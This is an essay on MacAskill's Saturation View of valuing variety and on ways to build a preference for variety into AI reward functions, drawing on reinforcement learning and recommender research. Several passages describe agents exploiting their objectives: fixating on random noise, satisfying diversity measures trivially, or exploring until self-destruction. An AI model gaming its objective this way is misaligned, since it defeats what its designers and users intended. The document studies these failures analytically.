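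This explanation is neater than ignoring every chance below some arbitrary size, an approach MacAskill finds unsatisfying. But it is much better at ruling out gambles on tiny chances when the current world is already very valuable than when it has little value. If today's world were worth only a million-billionth of the ceiling, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a nearly perfect world would be worth about a thousand times as much as keeping the one we have. Someone could therefore reject fanaticism in MacAskill's sense and still have to risk everything on a very small chance.

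### When more joy or suffering hardly counts

The ceiling also means that a trivial pleasure can matter more than a great benefit. Another reader of the newsletter imagines that nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M, while countless people have already had lives of perfect bliss. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving bliss to everyone whose life is now miserable. In the two-type example, after a million units of swimming, however many further swims there are can add only about 0.000001 of value in total. A new type of pleasure with just 0.001 units of welfare would add about a thousand times as much.

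Suffering raises a similar problem, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering" and considers part of the strongest case against his theory. Suppose the world already has 99 units of a particular kind of torture, which lower its value by 0.99. Another victim with 1 unit lowers it by only about 0.0001 more, compared with 0.5 if nobody had suffered that torture before. Adding this victim and one barely good experience of a new type, worth about 0.001, would make the world better overall. But as Häberli says in the forum discussion, the torture is just as bad for the victim even if others have suffered it too.

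MacAskill replies that any theory that limits badness and maximises expected value has an equally implausible implication. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains enormous suffering. They can do nothing or act, which would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If there is enough suffering already, the limit implies that they should act. He also suggests setting the limit so high that further suffering adds little badness only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies.

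If suffering instead adds up without limit, a minute chance of enough suffering could outweigh anything else. In MacAskill's extreme example, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering comes out better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minute chance of adding a huge number of lives just short of worth living.

He also considers setting the limit on badness further from zero than the limit on goodness. Some varied world of suffering would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. He isn't sure whether that is a problem or an advantage.

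Cosmos Institute concludes that a theory must either cap how much suffering counts or leave it uncapped, and that both options fail. MacAskill recognises a third option, which is to stop maximising expected value. Anyone who takes it can count each victim in full without letting tiny probabilities decide everything, but needs a different rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### Whether varied torture is worse

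If the Saturation View treats bad experiences like good ones, it implies that a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture is worse than one in which everyone suffers the same, equally painful torture. The varied hell can be worse even if each person in the uniform one suffers slightly more. In the forum discussion, JKM compares alternating between the worst possible torture and a slightly milder one with repeating only the milder one forever. JKM would choose the milder one because it involves less suffering. But the alternating tortures are both more varied and more painful, so we can't infer from this choice whether variety itself makes suffering worse.

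MacAskill has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse. Dante's hell and the Buddhist hells contain many kinds of torment, but he admits that they may vary because each punishment has to fit its sin. For Sisyphus, who must roll a boulder up a hill forever, the repetition is part of the horror.

In the follow-up to the Forethought paper, he says the theory doesn't have to treat varied torture as worse than uniform torture. It could have many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, which spreads over the whole map. Lives not worth living could then no longer add up to a good world by having varied joys and uniform pains, since the pains would no longer be confined to a corner of the map. But if the theory keeps its limit on badness, added suffering would count for very little in more cases. In a world full of other tortures, even a victim of a new kind of torture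 would count for hardly anything, whereas with many types of bad experience the new torture would count in full.

### Distant and past lives

A theory is separable if its ranking of two options never depends on people whose lives are exactly the same in both. The total view is separable, but the Saturation View isn't, because how much a new life adds depends on who else has lived.

MacAskill thinks anyone who values variety has to accept this, since a single life can't by itself make the world varied or repetitive. He argues that his theory is much less troubling than other theories that aren't separable. If two populations cover different parts of the map, their values add up. The ancient Egyptians therefore affect whether to create new people only if the new people's experiences would be similar to theirs. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, MacAskill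 thinks it would be quite natural to prefer creating something else.

MacAskill also suggests, more speculatively, that very similar people might be parts of one life in the sense that matters. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection. If a machine accidentally produced a perfect psychological copy of someone, with no causal link to the original, MacAskill thinks the copy would still seem to be that person. Most people find it less strange for earlier parts of a life to affect the value of later parts than for one person's life to affect the value of another's. His suggestion would therefore make the dependence easier to accept, but only for people with unusual views about personal identity.

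The problem arises only with enormous numbers, but Häberli doesn't find that reassuring. The Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous numbers, and MacAskill counts it against the total view. It would be inconsistent for him to dismiss his own theory's strange results by saying that such populations are unrealistic.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories that don't add up value agree, under certain circumstances, with a theory that does. Something similar is true of the Saturation View when a large background population stays fixed and we can change only a little. Each new experience is then worth its welfare multiplied by a weight for its region of the map. With x/(x + 1), the weight is 1 in an empty region and 0.0001 where the intensity is already 99. In practice, applying the theory would mean adding up welfare much as we would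 under the total view, but with weights we can't calculate unless we know what everyone else in the universe has experienced.

### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible kind of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. A reader of the Forethought follow-up points out that every kind would then already count as much as it can, so nothing anyone does could make the world better or worse. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that even murder would make no difference.

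MacAskill counts it as a strength of the theory that it gives every infinite world a finite value. Suppose a world contains infinitely many copies of one happy life, and we add a few happy people of very different types. On the total view, this doesn't improve the world, which was already infinitely good. The Saturation View says the world is now better, because it contains kinds of lives it lacked before.

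The theory handles another of his examples less well. He objects that the total view can't rank infinitely many people with a welfare of 2 above infinitely many with a welfare of 1. But if all these people have the same type and reach equally far, both groups bring their region exactly to its ceiling, so the simplest version of his theory can't rank the first group higher either.

He offers two responses. One is to accept that a full map can't get better, although he admits ours may well be full. The other, which he leans towards, is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. A region with infinite intensity would then fall short of its ceiling by an infinitely small amount, so another happy person would still make the world very slightly better. Two people's worth of welfare would also count for more than one person's, but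 only as a tiebreaker.

This restores the judgement that murder is bad in a full universe, but makes it only infinitesimally bad. Someone who isn't certain that the universe is full should act as if there is room left, because their act would make a finite difference if there is room and only an infinitesimal one if there isn't. But if the universe is in fact full, what they do still hardly matters, which is an odd result.

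### Unequal worlds

A commenter called Vitalik objected that the theory can favour inequality. Suppose a billion people have equal and fairly good lives, and there are some resources to spare. Sharing them out would add more of a kind of life that is already common. Giving them all to one person could create the world's first tycoon, and the theory can count that as the better outcome because it adds a new kind of life.

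In the two-type example, two swimmers with 5 units of welfare each make a world worth about 0.91. If one of them becomes a musician with 1 unit, the world is worth 5/6 + 1/2, or about 1.33. The change raises the world's value even though it reduces total welfare, makes welfare less equal, and leaves nobody better off.

MacAskill replies that the improvement comes from the music, not from the inequality. Because welfare isn't part of a type, making someone richer or poorer adds no variety unless the nature of their life changes too. He compares this to how someone who values art for its own sake may prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal world without any. If variety stays the same, he says, inequality is at best neutral, and a version of the theory that gives priority to the worse off would count it as bad.

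This is true on the grid, where all substantial experiences of a type light the same cells. But the full formula also allows happier experiences to reach further across the map. If they did, taking welfare from one swimmer to make another ecstatic could reach types of experience that no ordinary swim would. Inequality could then make the world better even though both people were still swimming. MacAskill could prevent this by giving all experiences above the barely good level the same reach.

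## How a preference for variety can be written into an AI system's objective

The Saturation View scores a whole world at once, but AI systems that learn to act usually receive scores one step at a time. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to maximize the total. Designers usually make each reward depend only on the current situation and the action taken, which gives the agent an additive objective.

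Suppose an agent chooses one activity for a household on each of ten evenings. Activity A is worth 1.0 and activity B is worth 0.9. Ten evenings of A score 10 and an even mix scores 9.5, so the agent chooses A every time. A cleverer agent would do the same, because each evening of B lowers the score by 0.1. Now suppose each repeat of an activity is worth 80% as much as the previous time. Ten evenings of A then score about 4.5, while five of each score about 6.4.

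An additive objective can still produce variety indirectly. If the reward is how much the household enjoys each evening, and the household tires of A, the agent will sometimes choose B. But an agent that could change people's moods might get more reward by removing their boredom and going back to A. To protect variety from this, the objective has to reward variety itself.

### What step-by-step rewards can't express

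In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with the usual kind of reward, which does not depend on anything that happened before the current situation. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable ways to behave, and a reward conveys the task if every acceptable way earns more than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some tasks no such reward exists.

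One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one situation. We can think of the situations as lunch and dinner, and the actions as serving soup and serving salad. Soup then salad and salad then soup are both acceptable. For soup then salad to earn more than soup twice, salad at dinner must earn more than soup at dinner. But then salad twice earns more than salad then soup. No choice of rewards avoids this if the reward at dinner can't depend on what was served at lunch.

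A designer could reward one particular varied day, such as soup at lunch and salad at dinner. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always pick out a single rule for acting, by giving 1 for each action that follows the rule and −1 for any other. But the designer has then fixed the menu in advance, and the agent will stick to it even if the kitchen runs out of good lettuce by dinner and serving the salad first would have been just as varied.

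The same limit applies to some preferences for sameness. Abel and colleagues show that no ordinary reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid when any direction is acceptable. They also tested random tasks in small environments and found some they could not express under nearly all the conditions they tried. The share they could express fell as the acceptable behaviors became more different from each other. This is a problem for expressing a preference for variety, since very different schedules can be equally varied.

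These are counterexamples, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes, and they don't give a general test for which tasks are expressible. Bowling and colleagues supplied one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). As Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, an ordinary reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth condition called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth condition implies that adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures never reverses the preference between them. Someone who wants varied meals violates it, because she prefers salad after soup and soup after salad. She can still satisfy the four standard axioms, so her preference needn't be irrational.

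Designers don't have to use a single reward, though. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards used together can pick out any set of acceptable behaviours, apart from some degenerate cases. In the example of the meals, one reward could count soups and another salads, and a day would be acceptable if each count reached 1. Abel and Ho list other ways of stating goals that can express more than an ordinary reward:

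- A constraint could require at least three evenings of B. The agent would then choose exactly three, since each one still costs 0.1.
- A lexicographic objective looks at a second goal only when the first is tied. It could express Baum and Owe's idea of variety as a tiebreaker, but the household would still get A every evening.
- A formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens when, could forbid the same activity two evenings running.

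### Giving the agent a memory

The most direct way to reward variety is to include the past in the agent's description of its situation. If "dinner" becomes "dinner after soup", the designer can reward the agent for choosing salad. But the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with time, as Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) point out in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent chooses one of ten activities each evening, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 evenings.

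The agent often needs to remember much less. If each repeat of an activity is worth 80% as much as the previous one, the agent needs to know only how often it has chosen each activity, and after 20 evenings there are about ten million possible sets of counts. To avoid repeating last night's activity, it needs to remember only what that activity was. Designers can build this limited memory with a reward machine, a simple device that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that such a machine keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one, so standard learning methods work again.

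Memory makes it possible to give an agent a preference for variety, but its designers still have to decide what it should remember and how heavily to penalise repetition. An agent penalised only for repeating its previous activity can avoid the penalty by alternating between two activities forever.

### Rewards that wear out and recover

People's enjoyment usually recovers after a break, and some objectives model this recovery. They come from bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a payoff. *Recharging Bandits* describes a version in which an option's expected payoff rises with the time since the agent last picked it, quickly at first and then more slowly.

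Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, keep a running level of satiation for each item. Leaving out random noise, the level at step t is

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁)

where u is 1 if the agent chose the item at that step and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the share of satiation that lasts from one step to the next. Choosing the item earns b − λsₜ, where b is its value when fresh and λ is how much satiation reduces the reward.

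Suppose b and λ are 1 and γ is 0.5. Playing one song repeatedly earns 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Alternating between two such songs settles at about 0.67 per play, and rotating through ten settles at about 0.999. Leqi and colleagues prove that when all items have the same values of b, γ and λ, cycling through them is the best plan. An agent that always picks the best item at the moment will follow this plan.

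If the items differ, always choosing the one with the highest immediate reward can lead to a total far below the best possible. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which one item yields 1 after a rest but almost nothing when repeated, and another always yields 0. A short-sighted agent keeps repeating the first item because even its reduced reward is more than 0. If each repeat yields 0.01, the agent collects 1.99 in 100 rounds, whereas alternating would yield 50. If rewards recover in the way Immorlica describes, the short-sighted agent always gets at least half of the best possible total.

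Finding the best schedule is computationally hard even for an agent that knows every payoff. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) gives an efficient method that, on average and in the long run, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total payoff. It calculates how long each item should ideally rest, then tries to fit these rest periods into one schedule.

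These objectives would suit someone who wants variety only as relief from satiation. They offer little to someone who wants more than that, because an item that has fully recovered is rewarded as if it were new. In the example with ten songs, adding an eleventh could raise the reward by less than 0.001 per play, so the agent would have almost no reason to look for one and could play the same ten for a billion years. These models also treat each item's satiation as separate, so ten barely different recordings of one song would earn as much reward as ten different songs.

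### Diminishing returns for whole sets

Another approach is to score everything the agent has done as a set, with each addition worth less when the set already contains more. Mathematicians call a score F submodular if, whenever a set A is part of a larger set B and v is an item outside B,

F(A with v) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v) − F(B)

An objective is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a small collection as it would to a larger one containing that collection. Such an objective favours variety when similar items reduce each other's contributions. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a drone surveying gorilla nests, where flying over a patch of forest yields less information if the drone has already surveyed the patch next to it. Not every submodular objective favours variety, because an additive score, in which an item adds the same amount to both collections, also meets the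 definition.

Under the Saturation View, each further experience of a kind, good or bad, changes total value less than the one before. The part of the view that deals with good experiences is therefore submodular, but the part that deals with suffering isn't, because its diminishing amounts are subtracted.

Submodular scores are useful partly because a simple procedure, the greedy method, works fairly well on them. It repeatedly adds whichever item raises the score most. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that when you pick a fixed number of items and extra items never lower the score, this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. It often does better. Suppose a library can buy two of three books and wants to cover as many topics as possible. The first book covers topics 1 to 4, the second covers 1, 2 and 5, and the third covers 3, 4 and 6.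 The greedy method buys the first book and then either of the others, covering five topics. The best choice is the second and third books, which cover all six.

The 63% guarantee fails for an agent whose choices affect what it can reach next. A tourist who always walks to the nearest interesting shop may end the day too far from the castle to see it. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score in every such problem, even if the agent knows exactly what each action will do. They still get good results in practice by rewarding each step for what it adds to the set so far. They also recover the guarantee in a special case where the agent can go almost directly to any state. Such problems have had "very limited attention", according to *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned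 Submodularity Graph* (2025).

A score for a set also does not depend on order unless the designer builds timing into it. Five evenings of A followed by five of B score the same as ten evenings that alternate between A and B, though most households would notice the difference.

### Scoring variety with a determinant

Determinantal point processes build similarity directly into the score. Physicists introduced them to model fermions, particles that can't share the same state, and *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) covers their use in machine learning. They are rules for drawing a set at random in which more varied sets are more likely. In the form that *MO-PaDGAN* (2020) uses to generate engineering designs, the probability of drawing a set S is proportional to

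(the product of qᵢ² over every item i in S) × det(K)

Here qᵢ is the quality of item i, and K is a table of how similar the items in the set are to each other. The determinant, det(K), is a number calculated from that table. For two items with similarity z, it is 1 − z².

Suppose every piece in a concert library has a quality of 1. Two Haydn quartets with a similarity of 0.9 score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while a quartet and a jazz number with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96, so the mixed pair is about five times as likely to be chosen. If the jazz number has a quality of only 0.7, the mixed pair scores about 0.47 and is still more than twice as likely. The score is a determinant. We can picture each item as an arrow whose direction represents its features, and the determinant is larger when the arrows point in different directions because they span a larger volume.

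Any set containing two exact copies scores 0, however good the items are. This rules out the replay future, but also a parent's second identical goodnight kiss. The method can also limit the size of the set. If the designer describes each item with only 20 numbers and calculates similarity from those in the standard way, every set of more than 20 items scores 0, because the arrows can point in at most 20 independent directions. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a short list than to planning a life.

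### Scoring how the agent spends its time

A designer can also score an agent on how it divides its time among states. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies objectives of this kind, which researchers call convex reinforcement learning. A common choice is entropy, which is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state and highest when it spends equal time in each.

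Suppose the household's agent maximises its average reward plus w times the entropy of its choices. It should choose A over B more than 99.99% of the time if w is 0.01, about 73% of the time if w is 0.1, and about 52% of the time if w is 1. So the agent's behaviour depends heavily on a number that the household would find hard to choose, since few people know how much enjoyment they would give up for a unit of entropy.

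Zahavy and colleagues show that no fixed reward can reproduce some of these objectives. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best plans always does the same thing in the same situation, but the best plan for entropy may have to choose at random. They instead keep changing the reward. If entropy is the only goal, the reward for each state can be minus the natural logarithm of its share of the agent's time so far, so a state that has taken up half the time gives a reward of 0.69 and one that has taken up 1% gives 4.6. The agent keeps moving towards states it has neglected, and the average of its successive plans approaches the best one.

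An objective that rewards variety averaged over many runs can be maximised even if no single run is varied. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse an example with three states in which every plan that maximises entropy picks a state at random and then stays there. Over thousands of runs the agent covers the states evenly, but each run is monotonous. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar mismatch between objectives averaged over infinitely many runs and the limited number of runs that happen in practice.

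If an objective averages over possible futures before measuring variety, a system could choose at random among a thousand different monocultures and still receive the maximum score. Only one future will happen, so the result would be a monoculture. To prevent this, the designer has to score each possible future for its own variety and then average the scores. But the agent may then have to keep track of what it has already done, which brings back the problem of memory.

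### Bonuses for novelty fade

Many reinforcement learning agents already receive rewards for novelty, but only to help them find other rewards. An agent in a maze may get no reward until it finds the exit, so designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes the total reward as the ordinary reward plus β times the bonus, where β sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus may depend on how rarely the agent has seen something, how badly it predicted what happened, or how much its predictions have improved.

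These bonuses are designed to fade. One common type equals 1/√(N + 1) for something the agent has encountered N times before, so the bonus is 1 for the first encounter and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. Suppose the household's agent gets this bonus for each activity and always chooses the one with the higher total. It will choose B fewer than 100 times and then choose A every evening, because the bonus for B will be too small to make up for the missing 0.1.

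Viteri and colleagues prove a related result for an environment with only four possible observations. In that environment, the long-run average of this bonus is zero whatever the agent does, so the bonus gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer a varied future. Bonuses for information can also run out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains that some agents explore less and less because they can gain only a finite amount of information.

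This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that a mind has no reason to keep exploring after it finds its best option. It also suggests that anyone who wants an AI system to value variety for its own sake can test an objective by asking whether it would still favour a mixture if the agent already knew everything about its environment. Satiating rewards, entropy and suitable scores for sets pass this test, but a bonus for learning fails because the agent would have nothing left to learn.

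### Random noise

An agent that seeks novelty can become fixated on randomness. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that changes channel at random. An agent rewarded for bad predictions will keep watching, because it can never learn to predict the next channel. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers tested the idea by putting such a television in a virtual maze. They explain that even with a perfect understanding of its environment, such an agent would seek out the most random events.

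One early solution was to ignore anything the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers made this solution fail by giving the agent a remote control that changed the channel. The problem also affects a popular later method that rewards unfamiliar observations. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using that method spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained to reach a goal without such a bonus. The agent with the bonus kept returning to the room even after it had found the goal.

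Viteri and colleagues show that the problem has causes other than imperfect learning. In their main example, an agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits and colours running. It already knows the rule that generates the display, so it can learn nothing from watching. Yet for runs of at least 64 steps, every plan that maximises their count-based bonus keeps the display running. The same is true of bonuses for surprise and of a bonus for how much the agent can influence what it sees next.

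Hou and colleagues instead reward the agent for improvements in its predictions. Static soon stops producing reward because the agent can't get better at predicting it. This reward helps an explorer, but not someone who wants variety after the learning is over, because familiar music also stops producing reward.

Two screens of static may differ in nearly every pixel, but a viewer sees the same grey fuzz. An agent rewarded for variety finds an endless supply of it in static only because its designer let it measure variety by differences in pixels.

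### Differences that don't matter

Even without randomness, any of these objectives can go wrong if the designer measures the wrong differences. If a concert planner's determinant compares recordings by their sound waves, the planner might fill a season with one quartet transposed into ten keys. Economists and ecologists also face the problem of choosing a distance, but a poor measure of diversity may do little harm when someone uses it to describe a forest. An AI system that maximises the same measure makes the problem worse, because it will look for the easiest way to raise its score.

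DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a method for getting an agent to learn many different skills without being told what those skills are. It gives the agent a random label at the start of each run and rewards it for behaving in a way that reveals the label. But a robot could meet the main requirement by standing still in ten slightly different places, as long as an observer could tell them apart.

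Using fewer features can create the opposite problem. If the concert planner compares pieces only by genre, it will treat every string quartet as the same, and playing one of them forever will not count as a loss. The designer has to include the differences people care about and leave out those they don't, and a mistake in either direction can lead back to something like the replay future.

### Novelty bought with harm

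An objective that rewards an agent only for reaching as many kinds of state as possible doesn't distinguish good new experiences from terrible ones. It gives a house fire the same credit as a first trip to the opera, so maximizing variety might mean including both.

Cohen and colleagues study agents guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep exploring, because it can never rule out that some untested course of action is better. They prove that if the agent can't keep its reward near the maximum forever, every event it could cause will eventually either happen or become impossible for it to cause. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so it will almost certainly end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and they count the latter as being incapacitated.

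The theorem concerns agents that explore to earn more reward, so it doesn't show that every agent that values variety will destroy itself. An agent could value variety only among things it already knows to be safe. A designer could also count only good kinds toward variety, as the Saturation View does when it gives good and bad experiences separate totals. In the determinant formula, a set scores 0 if any item in it is given a quality of 0.

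These safeguards depend on knowing which things are harmful before the agent tries them, but when something is really new, there may be no one who knows. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a human or artificial mentor. The agent asks the mentor to take over more often when it expects to learn more, and less often as it learns. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Relying on the mentor's judgement about what to try makes the agent safer, but it may never discover anything the mentor was too cautious to attempt.

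## Which questions to people reveal a preference for variety

Designers who want to learn from people how much weight to give variety can't do it by asking them to rate or compare single items. Suppose Ines and Tom both rate a thriller 9 out of 10, a comedy 8 and a documentary 7. They also give the same answers when asked which of two films is better. But Tom would happily watch the thriller every night, while Ines wants a varied week. A system that learns only from their ratings and comparisons will plan the same week for both.

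Asking people to choose films for several evenings at once can reveal how much they value variety. Suppose Tom and Ines both rate a thriller 9, a comedy 8 and a third kind of film 7. Suppose also that a plan is worth the sum of its ratings plus w points for each kind of film after the first, where w can differ between them. Three thrillers are then worth 27, two thrillers and a comedy 26 + w, and one film of each kind 24 + 2w. If Tom prefers three thrillers to two thrillers and a comedy, his w is below 1. If Ines prefers one of each to three thrillers, her w is above 1.5, and if she also prefers it to two thrillers and a comedy, her w is above 2.

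These answers show that Ines wants a mixture but not why. She may expect to tire of thrillers, or she may be unsure which film she'll like best. Asking about films she would watch a month apart would mostly remove the first reason, and asking about films she knows well would weaken the second.

Even the right question won't reveal a preference for variety if the system fits an additive model to the answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare sequences, in the form of short video clips, and trained agents on the answers. But they modeled each answer by adding up separate rewards for the moments in a clip. An additive model could fit Ines's choice only by treating it as a mistake or by overrating comedies and documentaries. Changyeon Kim and colleagues (2023) let the reward at each moment depend on what came before, which would allow their model to represent her preference.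 However, they tested it on simulated robots, not on anyone's taste for variety.

### Learning from sets that people like

People can also give examples of whole sets they like. desJardins, Eaton and Wagstaff (2006), in *Learning User Preferences for Sets of Objects*, describe a method that needs only one or more such sets, for instance playlists. For each feature of the items, such as a song's tempo, it estimates which values the person likes from how often they occur. It takes the average spread of values in the examples as the spread the person wants. A new set then scores

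(1 − α) × (how well its items match) + α × (how close its spread is to the desired spread)

A set can be too varied or too uniform, and someone can want variety in only one feature. For example, a person building a toy castle may want blocks of many sizes in similar colours.

A few of Ines's and Tom's weeks could be enough for this method to show that Ines wants more spread than Tom. It couldn't show how much enjoyment she would give up for it, because that depends on the weight α, which desJardins and colleagues set to 0.5 for everyone. *Improved Information Retrieval through Set-Based Preference*, a talk about search results, presents a way to estimate this weight for each person.

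The method worked well on artificial preferences about blocks, but less well on 2,352 songs from the playlists of three classical radio stations. Preferences learned from ten playlists per station had a correlation of about 0.87 with one another and about 0.86 with preferences learned from random selections of songs. desJardins and colleagues suspect the stations' playlists were too similar. If so, the method had mostly learned what classical radio sounds like, and little about any station's preferences.

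Another approach is to fit a determinantal point process to the sets people choose. *Low-Rank Factorization of Determinantal Point Processes for Recommendation* (2016) looks for the table L, which combines the items' qualities and similarities, that makes the observed sets most probable. For N observed sets, it maximises

the sum of log det(Lₙ) over every observed set n − N × log det(L + I)

where Lₙ is the part of the table for the items in set n, and I is a table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Suppose a shop sells two recordings. Out of 100 customers, 30 buy neither, 30 buy only the first, 30 buy only the second and 10 buy both. The best fit gives each recording a quality of 1 and the pair a similarity of about 0.82, since 1 − 0.82² is about a third. If all four outcomes were equally common, the similarity would be 0.

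But customers may have avoided buying both because they could afford only one, and this would still appear as similarity in the model. The model also can't represent items that people want more together than separately. If 70 customers had bought both recordings and 10 had made each of the other choices, no similarity value would fit, because even the lowest, 0, would be too high.

Finding the best table is hard. Gillenwater and Fox (2014), in *Expectation-Maximization for Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, improved the fit to new data by up to 16.5% over a simpler method on a product recommendation task. Without simplifying assumptions, doubling the number of items multiplies the computation by about eight. *Scalable Learning of Determinantal Point Processes with Kernel-Structured Interactions* (2026) reduces the computation by describing similarities with a few numbers per item, and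 adds a fixed amount to each item's own entry in the table. This addition removes the limit on set size, but a set containing two exact copies no longer scores 0.

### Asking what counts as different

A concert planner might count one quartet played in ten keys as ten different pieces. Listeners could prevent this by saying which pieces sound alike. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgments in quality-diversity search, which divides the possible solutions into kinds and looks for the best one of each. Designers usually have to define the kinds themselves, but this method learns them by showing people three items and asking which of two is more like the third. The system places each item on a map and moves similar items closer together. As the search finds better items, the system collects judgments about those too and redraws the map.

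On a simulated robot arm, this method scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and range of everything it found. The same search scored 74.8 when it was given the true differences, and 53.0 with the best method that used no feedback. However, a computer supplied the similarity judgements in this test.

For pictures, Ding and colleagues used a model trained on real people's judgements. They showed 50 people sets of images from their method and from an ordinary image generator. People preferred the method's more varied sets 58.4% of the time and the ordinary sets 31.9% of the time, and were otherwise undecided. They were comparing whole sets, but someone who wants only one good picture of a bear also has reason to prefer a varied set to choose from.

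*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns a measure of difference by asking people, and its results are closer to what they want than those of methods without feedback. Both methods could help a designer choose how to measure difference. Neither measures how much variety people want, so Ines and Tom could agree on every similarity question and still want different amounts of variety in their weeks.

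### Trials of varied recommendations

Recommendation services have tested variety on millions of people, mostly by measuring how much they watch, click and come back. In the short run, people often respond better to a narrower selection. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a four-day study in which people got varied video recommendations for two days and similar ones for two days, in either order. Their sessions were longer with the similar ones. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people clicked on 65.37% of standard recommendations and 62.07% of more varied ones, though they liked being able to choose variety.

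*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger trial on Spotify, with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Some saw the podcasts most popular with others of their age, gender and country, while the rest saw podcasts chosen to suit their taste in music. Over two weeks, the personalized picks increased listening by 28.90%. Among people who played any podcasts, each person's listening was 11.51% less varied with the personalized picks, while the group's listening was 5.96% more varied. The drop in individual variety may partly reflect which people the personalized picks persuaded to start listening. Still, these picks seem to have reduced variety within people's listening and increased it across people, and nobody asked the listeners which kind of variety they cared about.

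What people click on and listen to over a few days can be a poor guide to what they will want later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Experts from 15 platforms agreed that such reversals are rare, but they are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality.

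Longer trials of variety have been somewhat more favourable. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube diversified its home page for more than four months. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over time. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, tested another method on YouTube and found 0.05% more daily users and a 0.09% rise in "enjoyment", a measure that combines viewing time, surveys and checks on quality. Daily use peaked at a moderate setting, since stronger settings added variety but made the videos less relevant.

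Such gains don't show that viewers want variety for its own sake, because Wang and colleagues' method hedges against uncertainty about what a viewer wants. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants yoga and a 40% chance that she wants cookery, and that she would enjoy half of the videos of the kind she wants and none of the others. If she rejects a yoga video, the chance that she wants yoga falls to about 43%, so a cookery video should come next. Even Tom would get a mixed page if the system had too little evidence that he wanted a thriller.

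Two other trials have similar complications. *ConAlign* (2026) reports 0.069% more daily users and more varied viewing on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, but its method also recovers interests that earlier training had suppressed. *PinEqualizer* (2026) found that showing fresh content on Pinterest had short-term drawbacks but later brought back enough people to outweigh them. That content was new to the site but not necessarily different from what users had already seen.

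The effects may also be close to zero. In *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested three approaches to diversifying recommendations at different stages of a short-video service. The experiments included more than ten million users and lasted from 3 to 13 days. The average time spent on the service changed by between −0.026% and +0.141%.

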